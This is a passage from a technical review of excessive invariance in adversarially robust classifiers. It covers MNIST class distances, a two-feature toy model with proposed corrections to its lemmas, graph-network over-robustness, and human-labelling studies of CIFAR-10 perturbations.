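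*Cascading Robustness Verification* also puts the separation between MNIST training images of different classes at about 0.737. This is more than twice 0.3, so balls of radius 0.3 around two such images cannot overlap, and a model can keep its prediction constant in every training ball without contradicting any training label. But the separation covers only images in the dataset, so it does not show that larger radii are safe. People saw a new digit in about a fifth of the automated images at 0.3, which is less than half the distance from an original to the nearest real digit of another class.

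*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses MNIST and two collections of natural images. Its primary metric is certified accuracy, the share of validation images for which a verifier proves robustness within the ball. A certificate counts the same toward this metric even if people see two different digits within the ball.

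## Why overly robust models still do well on test data

Overly robust models lose little accuracy on ordinary test images, even though a model that keeps one label throughout a region containing two different digits is wrong somewhere in that region. The networks certified at a radius of 0.4 still classify at least 97% of clean test digits correctly.

An overly robust model should lose test accuracy when the data fill the whole input space. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019), Ding, Lui and colleagues consider points spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, where the label depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. A share 2ε of the points lies within ε of the boundary, so even the perfect rule has a robust error of 2ε. Lowering the model's threshold to 1/2 − ε would protect every point in the upper class, but the model would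 then mislabel a share ε of all points, and its robust error would still be 2ε. At a radius of 0.1, this change lowers ordinary accuracy from 100% to 90%, because the test data include points in the region where the model is wrong.

No handwritten digits seem to fall in the corresponding regions. Tramèr and colleagues separately ask whether an overly robust model can fit the training data and whether it can then generalize to test data.

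### Fitting the training images

To fit the training data at radius ε, a model must give each training image's label to every image in its ball. Tramèr and colleagues state that this is possible only if no two training images with different labels lie within ε of each other. Otherwise each would be inside the other's ball and need two labels.

The full, stricter requirement is that differently labelled training images be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, the image halfway between two of them would belong to both balls and need two labels. If the requirement is met, no image needs two labels, and some function fits every ball.

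This requirement depends only on the images in the dataset, not on how people would label the images between them. A model can therefore fit the training data perfectly at a radius well above the label-changing distance ε*(x).

MNIST easily meets the requirement under L∞, since nearly any two different digits are almost 1 apart. The edited digits that the robust models misclassified have grey strokes, which MNIST's cleaned scans lack. Under L0, the automated attack had to rotate, shift and resize training digits to bring them close to a source image, which suggests that the dataset also contains few close pairs under that norm. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large dataset of centred, straightened and binarized digits might not contain their altered images.

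### A more optimistic reading of the same distances

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured L∞ distances between classes in four image datasets and concluded that accuracy and robustness are compatible. The figures for SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's classes) leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images.

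| Dataset | Closest test and training images of different classes | Closest training images of different classes | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Every distance between classes is more than twice the attack radius. Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes of a distribution are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust at radius r.

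The classifier in the proof assigns each image to the closest class, where the distance to a class is the distance to its nearest member. An image from the distribution is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. A change smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier still assigns it to the same class.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic and attribute the one seen in practice to current training methods. To show that ordinary networks can represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust, they trained one with access to the MNIST test set. It reached 99.99% accuracy on clean images and 99.98% under attack at a radius of 0.1. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies the difficulty as learning robust classifiers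 that generalize.

The theorem is correct, but it counts the original label as the right answer everywhere in the ball. If r exceeds the label-changing distance, the closest-class rule is itself an overly robust model.

Suppose a 1 and a 7 differ only in the darkness t of the bar at the top. The dataset contains the 1 with t = 0 and the 7 with t = 1, which are a distance of 1 apart. Suppose also that people read a 7 once t reaches 0.3. The closest-class rule switches from 1 to 7 at t = 0.5, so it is robust to every change below 0.5 around both images but wrong when t is between 0.3 and 0.5. Adding more scanned 1s and 7s would not reveal the mistake unless some of them had a bar that faint.

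For the MNIST training set, the closest-class rule is robust up to a radius of about 0.37, half the smallest distance between classes. Human judges already saw a new digit in some edited images at the smaller radius of 0.3. Yang and colleagues use a radius of 0.1 for MNIST, where label changes are probably rare, so their optimism seems justified at that radius.

At 0.4, fitting every training image would require images of different classes to be more than 0.8 apart, but the closest pair is 0.737 apart. Such conflicts must be rare, because the average distance from a training image to the nearest one of another class is 0.990, and no distance can exceed 1. At most about 5% of training images can therefore have a differently labelled neighbour within 0.8.

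Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about whole distributions, while their measurements are of finite datasets. They accept that some dogs may look like cats, but think such images are too rare to appear in the test sets. Tramèr and colleagues give a similar explanation for MNIST. The two groups disagree about whether images missing from the test set matter. These images do matter for a defence against someone who makes images on purpose.

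### Why fitting is not enough

Separation explains how a model can be constant on every training ball, but not why it is robust around test images. CIFAR-10 is also well separated, yet robustness on its training images mostly fails to transfer to test images. Yang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model was about 50 percentage points more accurate under attack on training images than on test images. For the smaller of their two MNIST networks, trained at 0.1, the gap was under 3 points.

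MNIST test digits are not especially close to training digits, either. Yang and colleagues gave every image a random label and measured the distance from each test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The average was 0.904. Since about nine in ten training images have a different random label, this is nearly the average distance to the nearest training image overall. Balls of radius 0.4 overlap only when their centres are at most 0.8 apart, so the ball around a test digit often doesn't touch the ball around its nearest training digit.

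A model that memorized the training balls would therefore have no label for many test balls. To generalize, a model needs a property that the digits of a class share and that persists under large changes to the pixels. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that MNIST must contain overly robust features, which predict the label in the dataset but stay the same under changes that alter the true label.

In one sense this conclusion is automatic, because the output of a robust model that generalizes is itself an overly robust feature. The certified network's output, for example, predicts the label and survives changes of 0.4 to the image. Tramèr and colleagues also make a more informative claim, that cleaning the data can create such features, and they argue for it with a small mathematical model.

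### The two-feature model

The model generates an input with d + 2 features, and the first two matter most. A constant k > 1 sets the amount of noise.

1. Draw the class z, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Set x₁ = z/2.
3. Set x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and x₂ = −z otherwise.
4. Draw the remaining d features independently from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k.

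The oracle uses only the first feature, so O(x) = sign(x₁). Since x₁ is always 1/2 or −1/2, no L∞ change below 0.5 can alter the true label.

In the real world, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. The small features are almost as useless, since even their sum has the right sign only about 54% of the time.

To represent a dataset cleaned of unusual inputs, Tramèr and colleagues then lower k to 1 + α, where α is a small positive number. This leaves x₁ unchanged but makes the other features less noisy. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the class 95.5% of the time, and the sum of the small features has the right sign about 83% of the time. Finally, labelling mistakes flip each oracle label with a small probability δ, giving the dataset label y.

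Lemma 7 states that the overly robust model f(x) = sign(x₂) has accuracy above 1 − α/2 on the cleaned data, even against L∞ changes of up to 0.99, but agrees with the oracle 0% of the time under such changes.

The proof has two parts. Since x₂ is 1 or −1, a change of 0.99 cannot alter its sign, so the model's robust accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy. But a change just over 0.5 can flip the sign of x₁, and with it the true label. If the model classifies an input correctly, an attacker can create an invariance adversarial example by flipping x₁ and leaving x₂ unchanged. If the model is already wrong, the attacker doesn't need to change the input.

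The table compares this model with the true rule when α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

| | sign(x₁), the true rule | sign(x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on cleaned data | 99% | 94.5% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.4 | 99% | 94.5% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.99 | 0% | 94.5% |
| Agreement with the oracle after the worst change of up to 0.99 | 100% | 0% |
| Agreement with the oracle on unaltered, uncleaned data (k = 100) | 100% | 50.5% |

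On a benchmark at radius 0.99, sign(x₂) would score far higher than the true rule, and the mistake would not show up on a test set drawn from the cleaned data. The example also shows that the distance between classes in a dataset is a poor guide to the distance at which the true label changes. Among the 95.5% of cleaned inputs where x₂ matches the class, opposite classes are 2 apart, but the true label changes at a distance of 0.5.

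### An error in Lemma 7, and a larger one in Lemma 6

The accuracy of 94.5% in the table is below the 95% that Lemma 7 promises. The published proof takes the probability that x₂ equals the label y to be (1 + 1/(1 + α))/2, or 95.5%. But this is the probability that x₂ equals the class z, and the label differs from z with probability δ. With the noise included,

accuracy of sign(x₂) = 1 − (α/2 + δ)/(1 + α)

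This reaches 1 − α/2 only if δ is at most α²/2, which is 0.005 when α = 0.1. Lowering the guarantee to 1 − α/2 − δ fixes the problem. The conclusion still holds, because the model is still highly accurate and its predictions stay the same under changes almost twice as large as those that alter the true label.

Lemma 6 concerns the opposite error. According to the lemma, the Bayes optimal classifier (the most accurate rule possible on the cleaned data) agrees with the oracle with probability at least 1 − δ, but an L∞ change proportional to 1/√d can reduce the agreement to 0%.

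In the published proof, sign(x₁) alone has accuracy 1 − δ. The optimal classifier is the sign of a weighted sum of all the features, where each of the d small features has a weight proportional to 1/√d. Changing each small feature by an amount proportional to 1/√d can therefore shift the sum by an amount proportional to d × (1/√d) × (1/√d) = 1, which doesn't depend on d. A large enough shift flips the prediction, while x₁ and the true label stay the same.

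Using the small features cannot improve accuracy, because x₁ alone determines the class and the labelling mistakes are unrelated to anything else in the input. The rule sign(x₁) is therefore already optimal, and no input change smaller than 0.5 affects its output. Tramèr and colleagues added the label noise to stop classifiers from trivially learning the oracle's rule, but this kind of noise does not prevent that.

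Moving the noise from the label to x₁ would repair both lemmas. Let the dataset label be z, and let x₁ be z/2 with probability 1 − δ and −z/2 otherwise. The oracle still depends only on x₁, so it disagrees with the label with probability δ, but the other features now contain information about the label that x₁ doesn't. This in effect assumes that annotators who mislabel an input are following its superficial features. The proof of Lemma 7 then holds as published, because x₂ matches the label 95.5% of the time.

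For Lemma 6, let S be the sum of the small features divided by √d, which is z on average. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the optimal classifier becomes approximately

sign(4.6 × sign(x₁) + 3.0 × x₂ + 1.8 × S)

If all the features point to the positive class, the total is about 9.5, and an attacker must lower S by a little over 5 to change the prediction. With 10,000 small features, this requires changing each by about 0.05, a tenth of what would alter the true label. The optimal classifier agrees with the oracle on at least a 1 − 2δ fraction of unaltered data, which is slightly below the lemma's bound.

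### Bright pixels and the digit 8

Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of pixels above 1/2 as a counterpart to x₂ in MNIST. An 8 has a lot of ink, so this number is fairly predictive of the class in MNIST. They presume that it would be of very little use for telling whether an arbitrary readable image shows an 8, since people also recognize an 8 written small or with a thin pen. MNIST's digits are all similar in size and source, and lowering k has the same effect in the mathematical model.

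The count of bright pixels also changes little under large L∞ perturbations, because at a radius of 0.4 neither a background pixel at 0 nor an ink pixel at 1 can cross the threshold of 1/2. An attacker can fade the left side of an 8 until people see a 3 while barely changing the count. The same is true of anything computed from a thresholded image, as in the toy classifier of Jacobsen and colleagues.

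The pixel count illustrates the idea, but it is not evidence that trained models use such a count. Tramèr and colleagues don't report how well the count predicts labels on MNIST or on less tidy handwriting, though both would be easy to measure.

Ding and colleagues provide some evidence that tidying images makes the models trained on them more robust. They rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1, which hardly changes how the digits look, and trained a provably robust model on the result. Its provable robust error was 3.00%, and its accuracy on clean images was 97.65%. The same method had a robust error of 37.70% on the original MNIST. Rounding barely changes how visible a faint new stroke would be to a person, so the improvement probably does not come from an increase in how far an image must move before its label changes. But nobody tested this model on label-changing images, so it is unclear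 how much of the extra robustness is excessive.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* attributed excess invariance to classifiers' reliance on a few highly predictive features. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) later added that networks tend to ignore whatever does not help separate a dataset's classes, and that adversarial training exploits this tendency. Faint strokes probably don't help separate the classes in MNIST, because the digits differ in where their dark strokes are.

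### Does robust training favour such features?

In the two-feature model, robust training should favour the true rule at any radius below 0.5 and x₂ at any radius above it. The MNIST models showed no such switch. Even those trained at a radius of 0.1 made more errors on label-changing digits than an undefended model did.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022), a later analysis, predicts a more gradual shift. It studies linear regression with "core" features, which determine the output, and "spurious" features, which are only correlated with it. An L∞ attacker can shift a linear model's output by up to ε times the sum of its absolute weights. A feature with larger values needs a smaller weight to produce the same output, so relying on it gives the attacker less influence.

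In the two-feature model, predicting z from x₁ requires a weight of 2, so an attacker can shift the output by 2ε. Predicting z from x₂ requires a weight of only 1, which limits the shift to ε but makes some predictions wrong. x₂ has this advantage at every radius, and the advantage grows with the radius.

Moayeri and colleagues found that L∞ training increased reliance on spurious features only when they had a larger scale than the core features, as x₂ does. The reliance grew with both the scale and the radius. Under L1 and L2, no difference in scale was necessary, because using more features forces the attacker to spread a limited budget over them. This gradual increase fits the MNIST results better than a sudden switch does, although a linear regression is very different from a digit classifier.

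They also tested twenty adversarially trained networks on five benchmarks of natural images and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did. This supports the idea that robust training can make a model rely more on features that are irrelevant to the true label. The benchmarks measured sensitivity to backgrounds and accuracy when the usual backgrounds changed, so the results do not show excess invariance within a norm ball.

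### Graph networks with a computable true label

The need for human judges limits tests on digits. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using artificial graphs generated by known rules. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes, and a graph neural network predicts a node's class from its own features and its links to other nodes. Two nodes are linked with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they do not, so a typical node has about three links within its class and fewer than one outside it.

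One can calculate the most likely class of any node from these rules, even after an attacker has changed its links. Gosch and colleagues use this class as the true label. They call a model over-robust at a node if it classifies the node correctly but keeps that prediction after a permitted change to the links alters the most likely class. This matches the definition of an invariance adversarial example, with links in place of pixels.

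Adding a few links is often enough to change a node's class. Where a node's own features identify its class only 59% of the time, adding one link to a node of the other class changed the most likely class for 11% of nodes. Adding three changed it for 54%, and four for 73%. The usual limits on the number of changed links therefore allow many changes that alter the true label.

Gosch and colleagues then calculated how much of a model's measured robustness lies beyond that point. If a prediction stays the same through ten link changes but the most likely class stays the same through only seven, 30% of the robustness is over-robustness. They allowed as many changes as the node had links. In the setting above, over-robustness made up 30.3% of the measured robustness of a graph convolutional network, a common type of graph network.

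That figure comes from a deliberately weak attack designed for the study, which links a node to the most similar nodes of the other class so that the model's prediction is slow to change. Under Nettack, a much stronger attack, the share was 11.4%. The effect therefore depends heavily on the attack, but it does not disappear under a strong one. Under strong attacks, accounting for changed labels also did not alter the ranking of models by robustness.

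Adding label propagation, which spreads the known training labels along the links, reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy. This suggests that some over-robustness comes from not using available information about the true class. Gosch and colleagues also prove that the most accurate classifier for a newly added node can avoid both kinds of error, which extends the result of Suggala and colleagues to graphs.

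These experiments confirm, in a setting where the labels are beyond dispute, that a model can do well on test data and still keep its prediction after the true label has changed. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because the graph networks had ordinary rather than robust training and their training data had not been cleaned. Test accuracy probably stays high for a simpler reason, which is that randomly generated nodes rarely have as many links to the wrong class as an attacker would give them. The same kind of explanation applies to MNIST.

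No formula gives the true labels for real graphs. On Cora-ML, a standard node-classification dataset, the typical prediction for a node with a single link stayed the same through more than ten link changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most stable predictions are over-robust, but they leave this as a conjecture because they have no true labels for the altered graphs.

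## Label-changing perturbations of natural images

The search that turns one digit into another compares pixels directly, so it does not work on photographs. Jacobsen et al. and Tramèr et al. instead edited a few ImageNet photographs and measured the size of the edits.

### Replacing a small object

In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues replaced the ball in a photograph of a tennis ball with a strawberry, a change with an L2 norm of 23.2. They also made a barely visible change to the same photograph, with a norm of 24.3. Any L2 ball around the original photograph that contains the second picture therefore also contains the strawberry picture. They acknowledge that the strawberry picture is ambiguous because it shows two objects. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with a norm of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry, with a norm of 22. In both cases,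 random noise with the same norm is invisible.

Small objects make this hard to avoid because L2 adds up changes over the whole picture. Suppose an object covers a share a of the image, and replacing it changes its pixel values by a typical amount c (the root mean square). Noise with the same L2 length, spread evenly over the picture, changes each value by only

c × √a

An object of 40 by 40 pixels covers about 3% of an ImageNet image at the common size of 224 by 224. If replacing the object changes its pixel values by 0.3, the edit has an L2 length of about 21, close to the published examples. Noise of the same length, spread over the whole image, changes each value by about 0.05, or 14 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. For an object half as wide and tall, the matching noise is only 7 steps. For any level of noise that a model has to tolerate, some objects are therefore small enough to replace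 within the same L2 radius.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that any dataset with small objects will have this problem. The geometry supports this conclusion, but they demonstrate it with only three photographs, which no panel of judges evaluated. The photographs show that a norm ball can contain label-changing images, but not how a model behaves inside the ball.

The argument does not carry over to L∞, where replacing a small object takes as large a perturbation as replacing a large one. Painting over a goldfinch changes some pixels by a large part of their range, however few pixels the bird covers. An attacker with a small L∞ limit has to build the new object out of faint changes.

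### Faint changes at growing radii

CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, such as horse, dog, ship and truck. Its usual L∞ radius is 8/255, or about 0.03, which is about a tenth of the smaller MNIST radius at which people saw new digits.

Tramèr et al. cite three earlier results at larger radii, by Co et al., Sharif et al. and Tsipras et al. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain et al., 2022) describes what happens at three radii on CIFAR-10.

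| L∞ radius | Share of pixel range | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 3% | The label never changes (Addepalli and colleagues) |
| 16/255 | 6% | A cat looks like a shower curtain print (Co); a frog looks partly like a deer (Addepalli and colleagues) |
| 25/255 | 10% | Changes reliably fool human labellers on CIFAR-10 (Sharif) |
| 32/255 | 13% | Pictures blend one CIFAR-10 class into another (Tsipras) |

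The pattern of a change matters as much as its size. Tramèr and colleagues note that a random change of 16/255 means nothing to a viewer, but a structured change of the same size can suggest a shower curtain. They mention human labellers only for Sharif's result, so the other two results may rest on the researchers' own view of the images. They also suspect that some defences aimed at 32/255 are already too invariant.

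Addepalli and colleagues make the strong claim that changes of up to 8/255 are imperceptible, so every image in the ball keeps its label, and they illustrate this with example pictures. They consider robustness at 32/255 irrelevant in practice, because many attacks of that size alter what people see. They also report that a picture's contrast is related to whether an attack can flip its label within a given radius. Low-contrast pictures are presumably easier to flip, since a few brightness steps can hide or create an edge in them.

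For four existing methods, accuracy on unaltered images was 80% to 84% after training at 8/255, but only 65% to 75% after training at 16/255. For two of the four, robust accuracy at 16/255 also fell. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the drops to conflicting labels, as when the model must classify a picture as a frog although it now looks partly like a deer.

Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are about 54/255 apart, so no image needs two labels at a radius of 16/255. The conflict must therefore come from the difficulty of learning a rule that generalizes. A network that learns to ignore deer-like features on a frog may get worse at recognizing deer. On MNIST, overly robust models lost little ordinary accuracy, so they could not have faced this difficulty to the same degree.

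### Pictures that fooled a robust model

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested the standard radius with human judges in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They first trained a large network, partly on 300 million synthetic images. It classified 93.68% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They then attacked it at 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that includes modified versions of PGD. Its accuracy fell to 73.71%, which left 2,629 images misclassified.

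Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 altered images and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. They worked at home or in the office over several days, so time pressure does not explain their mistakes. They also labelled the original versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, labelled the altered images too.

On average, the people gave the original label to about 64% of the altered images, and GPT-4 did so for 44%. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals. They were therefore right on about 89% of the originals if the 25% is in percentage points, or about 85% if it is a relative drop. Either way, they mislabeled more than a tenth of the originals, which accounts for roughly 30% to 40% of their error rate on the altered images.

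The network's 2,629 failures include 632 test images that it misclassified before any attack. The judges saw each altered picture before its original, so practice or memory may have improved their answers on the originals. GPT-4 did not label the originals, so its mistakes could be due to the attack or just to the small size of the pictures.

Bartoldson and colleagues call an altered image valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, most of the people gave the same new label as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images "deceptive" and the other invalid images "ambiguous". In the deceptive examples they show, the attack seems to have added features of birds, deer or dogs.

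The rule leans towards calling an image valid. If a picture of a horse now looks equally like a horse and a dog, and each of the four judges picks one at random, at least two will say "horse" 69% of the time. That figure excludes pictures that stay valid because one person confidently sees a horse, which is enough even if the other two people and GPT-4 all see a dog. The plurality rule from the MNIST study would label such a picture a dog.

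The figure of 727 could still be too high as a count of changed labels. Bartoldson and colleagues did not require people to have classified the original correctly, so some invalid images may have been unclear before the attack. Ambiguous images also do not count as label-changing, because they have lost their old class without clearly gaining a new one. The 284 deceptive images best fit the definition of a label-changing image. They make up about 2.8% of the test set, compared with the 26% of digits whose labels changed after handmade edits at 0.3.

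AutoAttack was designed to fool the network, so any effect on people was a by-product. A search aimed at people would probably find label-changing images for more than 2.8% of the test set. Even so, some images changed class after a perturbation of 8/255, about a seventh of the distance between the closest pair of training images from different classes.

### The model was often right

On MNIST, the robust models kept the old label when people saw a new digit. On the deceptive CIFAR-10 images, the network's prediction changed to the new class that people saw. The benchmark counted these CIFAR-10 predictions as errors, although they are correct if people's labels are the true ones.

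The study could not have found invariance errors because the judges saw only altered images to which the network had given a label other than the original. Any image whose class changed while the network kept the old label would be among the other 7,371, which nobody examined. The lower bound from the network's robust accuracy of 73.71% guarantees some invariance errors only if more than 26.29% of test images have a label-changing image within the radius.

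To correct the benchmark, Bartoldson and colleagues remove the 727 invalid images from the test set. The network then gets 7,371 of the remaining 9,273 images right, or 79.49%. If they removed only the ambiguous images and counted the new class as correct for the deceptive ones, it would get 7,655 of 9,557 right, or about 80.1%.

Both corrections can only raise the score, since the judges checked only the network's failures. A complete correction would also check the network's apparent successes for label changes and count each one as an error. The list of invalid images is also specific to this network, because an attack on another model would alter the same photographs differently. Using one list for every model on a leaderboard could therefore remove photographs that stay readable when some of those models are attacked.

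To limit label changes when testing at 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues use attacks that do not follow the model's gradient, which they find tend to preserve what people see. This avoids the need for judges. But one of their models, adversarially trained at 16/255, has a robust accuracy of 27% under a gradient-based attack and 32% under a gradient-free one. The difference could arise because the gradient-based attack produces label-changing images or because the gradient-free attack is weaker, and the scores alone do not show which.

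### What the human score of 90.46% assumes

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate how well people would do on the whole attacked test set. The average person gave the original label to about 1,675 of the 2,629 images. They add the 7,371 images that the network got right, on the assumption that people would get all of those right too:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.46%

The same assumption gives GPT-4 a score of 85.31%. Without the invalid images, the human estimate rises to 96.46%.

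The assumption is generous, because people make some mistakes even on unaltered photographs. If they misread 2% of the 7,371 images, the estimate would fall to about 89%. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore describe the figure as an upper bound. The figure measures how often the original label remains visible in images made to fool a particular network. They also note that it does not measure people's robustness, since the images were not made to fool people.

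Three judges are too few to show how much people in general would vary, and these three belonged to the team testing the idea. They knew from the web page that they were guessing perturbed images, and they could see running scores, so they could have learned to look for the original object in the perturbed image. That would have made the images seem more valid than they would to a stranger. But they might also have been quicker to see a new class because they expected one. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of judges and have put some of the images in a public online quiz.

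They find support for the 90% figure in a separate calculation. From hundreds of training runs, they fitted a formula that predicts a network's loss under attack from its number of parameters N and its number of training images D. For perfect synthetic data, the formula is

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

As N and D grow without limit, the loss approaches 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90% using the formula accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. Reaching that accuracy would take an estimated 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

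This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A second formula that they fitted to the same kind of data has a floor of 0.52, which the same conversion puts at about 87% accuracy. The conversion predicts accuracy under a PGD attack, which they say tends to be about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. The fit used only one type of network, so a different architecture might have a different limit.

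The invalid images do not prevent a model from scoring above 90%. A more invariant model could keep the original label on them, as the certified MNIST network did. Bartoldson and colleagues are right that perfect robust accuracy is the wrong goal at this radius, but their results do not show that it is impossible.

### Why attacks on robust models can fool people

The deceptive images contradict Addepalli and colleagues' claim that no change within 8/255 alters the label. The claim may still hold for most images that attacks produced at the time, when the existing defences they list had robust accuracies of only 48% to 50% at 8/255. An attack on a weak model can succeed with a pattern that people do not notice. A stronger model resists many of those patterns, so the attack has to change something that both the model and people use to recognize the object. Addepalli and colleagues also observe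 that attacks on robust models tend to produce images resembling the other class, although they describe this happening at large radii.

Bartoldson and colleagues summarize two earlier human studies that fit this explanation. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues attacked ordinary networks and found that the resulting images fooled people who saw them only briefly, but generally not people who had enough time. In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues changed high-resolution ImageNet pictures by L2 distances so small that researchers often call such changes unnoticeable. The changes altered people's answers, and more easily when the attacked network had been made robust. People could fail to find the correct class even with extra time.

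Label changes may also occur during training. Bartoldson and colleagues applied their ten-step PGD training attack to one picture of a horse, and the result looked like a horse, a dog or something in between. AutoAttack made the same picture look like a dog. The frequency of such changes can't be estimated from one example. If they are common, adversarial training at 8/255 sometimes teaches a network to label images as horses when people see dogs.

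Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, assume the opposite, that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. They study a different kind of error by starting from random noise and adjusting it until a network assigns it to a class with more than 90% confidence. They then estimate the number of independent directions in which the resulting images vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images vary in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 directions, while real photographs of one class vary in about 10 to 20. For the most robust networks, the number is still about 250 by one measure.

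Most of the generated images look like noise to people. They therefore show that networks confidently label pictures that belong to no class, and the definition of an invariance example excludes such pictures. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figure of 10 to 20 covers only natural photographs. People still see a cat when a photograph of one has a trace of noise in any direction, so the full set of pictures they would call cats extends in all 3,072 directions.

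One of their results does bear on label changes. For a network with 71% robust accuracy, some images that started as noise turned into recognizable horses, dogs and deer. Dogs and deer are also among the animals whose features appear in the deceptive images. The connection is loose, but it supports the idea that pushing a robust network towards a class can produce an image that people see as that class.

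### Small gaps at the top of the leaderboard

In April 2026, RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, still ranked the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 73.71%. The second entry, MeanSparse, modifies that network and scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but another attack reduced its score to 73.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% under AutoAttack for a different type of network, which would be the highest of these scores if it withstands other attacks.

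These scores are all well below 90%, so most of the remaining errors are probably real. But the gaps between the scores are less than two percentage points, or fewer than 200 test images, while people could not reliably identify the original class in 727 of the images that fooled the top-ranked network. Excess invariance alone could therefore determine the ranking.

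## Training models against both errors

*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) notes that most adversarial training methods still give perturbed images the labels of their originals. If a perturbation turns a 3 into a 5, these methods can therefore train a model to classify the 5 as a 3.

Researchers have tried changing the training images, their labels, the prediction the model should make inside the ball, and the region where it should make that prediction. Those who changed the images or labels also tested their models on digits that people had relabelled. The others mostly report accuracy on unaltered images and robust accuracy, neither of which can reveal an invariance error. It is still common to frame the problem in terms of these two scores, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) aims to reconcile them.

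### Rotating and shifting the digits

The overly robust rule in the two-feature model, sign(x₂), works only because x₂ predicts the class in the cleaned data. Tramèr and colleagues point out that someone who knows x₂ and the small features are irrelevant can randomize them in the training data. The rule is then right only half the time. At a radius of 0.99, an attacker can flip x₁, so no other rule does better. Training at that radius would then visibly fail instead of producing a model with 94.5% robust accuracy.

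For MNIST, they used small rotations and shifts, which leave a digit's class unchanged. During training, the attack tried ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each image, ran 40 steps of PGD on each, and kept the most damaging result. They trained models at L∞ radii from 0 to 0.4. For radii of 0.25 and above, training had to begin at a smaller radius, so they started at 0.2 and raised it by 0.05 every five passes over the data.

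The automated attack on digits also moves training images around and then limits the change to each pixel. Tramèr and colleagues therefore expected models to struggle to be robust at large radii, where they would have to give some images a label that people reject. Robust accuracy did fall as the radius grew. Models trained with rotations and shifts agreed with people more often on the L∞ images at 0.4 than models trained without them, but at large training radii they still did worse than an undefended model.

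The fall in robust accuracy could be a sign that a radius is too large, but it could also happen when no label changes, because resisting rotations, shifts and pixel changes together is harder than resisting pixel changes alone. The gain in agreement is also hard to interpret. It comes from 37 images, each of which blends a test digit with a rotated or shifted training digit, and a model trained on such digits may recognize them more easily.

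Rotations and shifts also barely change the number of bright pixels, which Tramèr and colleagues gave as an example of an overly robust feature. Varying the digits' size and stroke thickness would target that feature more directly.

### Giving changed digits their new labels

Rauter and colleagues added 500 label-changing images from the automated attack to the training set. They used PGD at an L∞ radius of 0.3 and the same small architecture as Madry and colleagues. They tried two sets of labels for these images, one chosen by a vote of ten people and one supplied by the algorithm. To measure invariance errors, they counted how often the network gave the human label to the 100 handmade images from Tramèr and colleagues.

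| Training | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement on handmade images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then algorithm's labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial, then algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary, then human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
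| Adversarial and human labels together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows show the familiar tradeoff, since adversarial training lowered agreement by 22 points.

Training on the algorithm's labels gave much worse results. If these are the labels of the source images, the network was learning to keep the original label on images that people labeled differently after the change, which would explain the low agreement.

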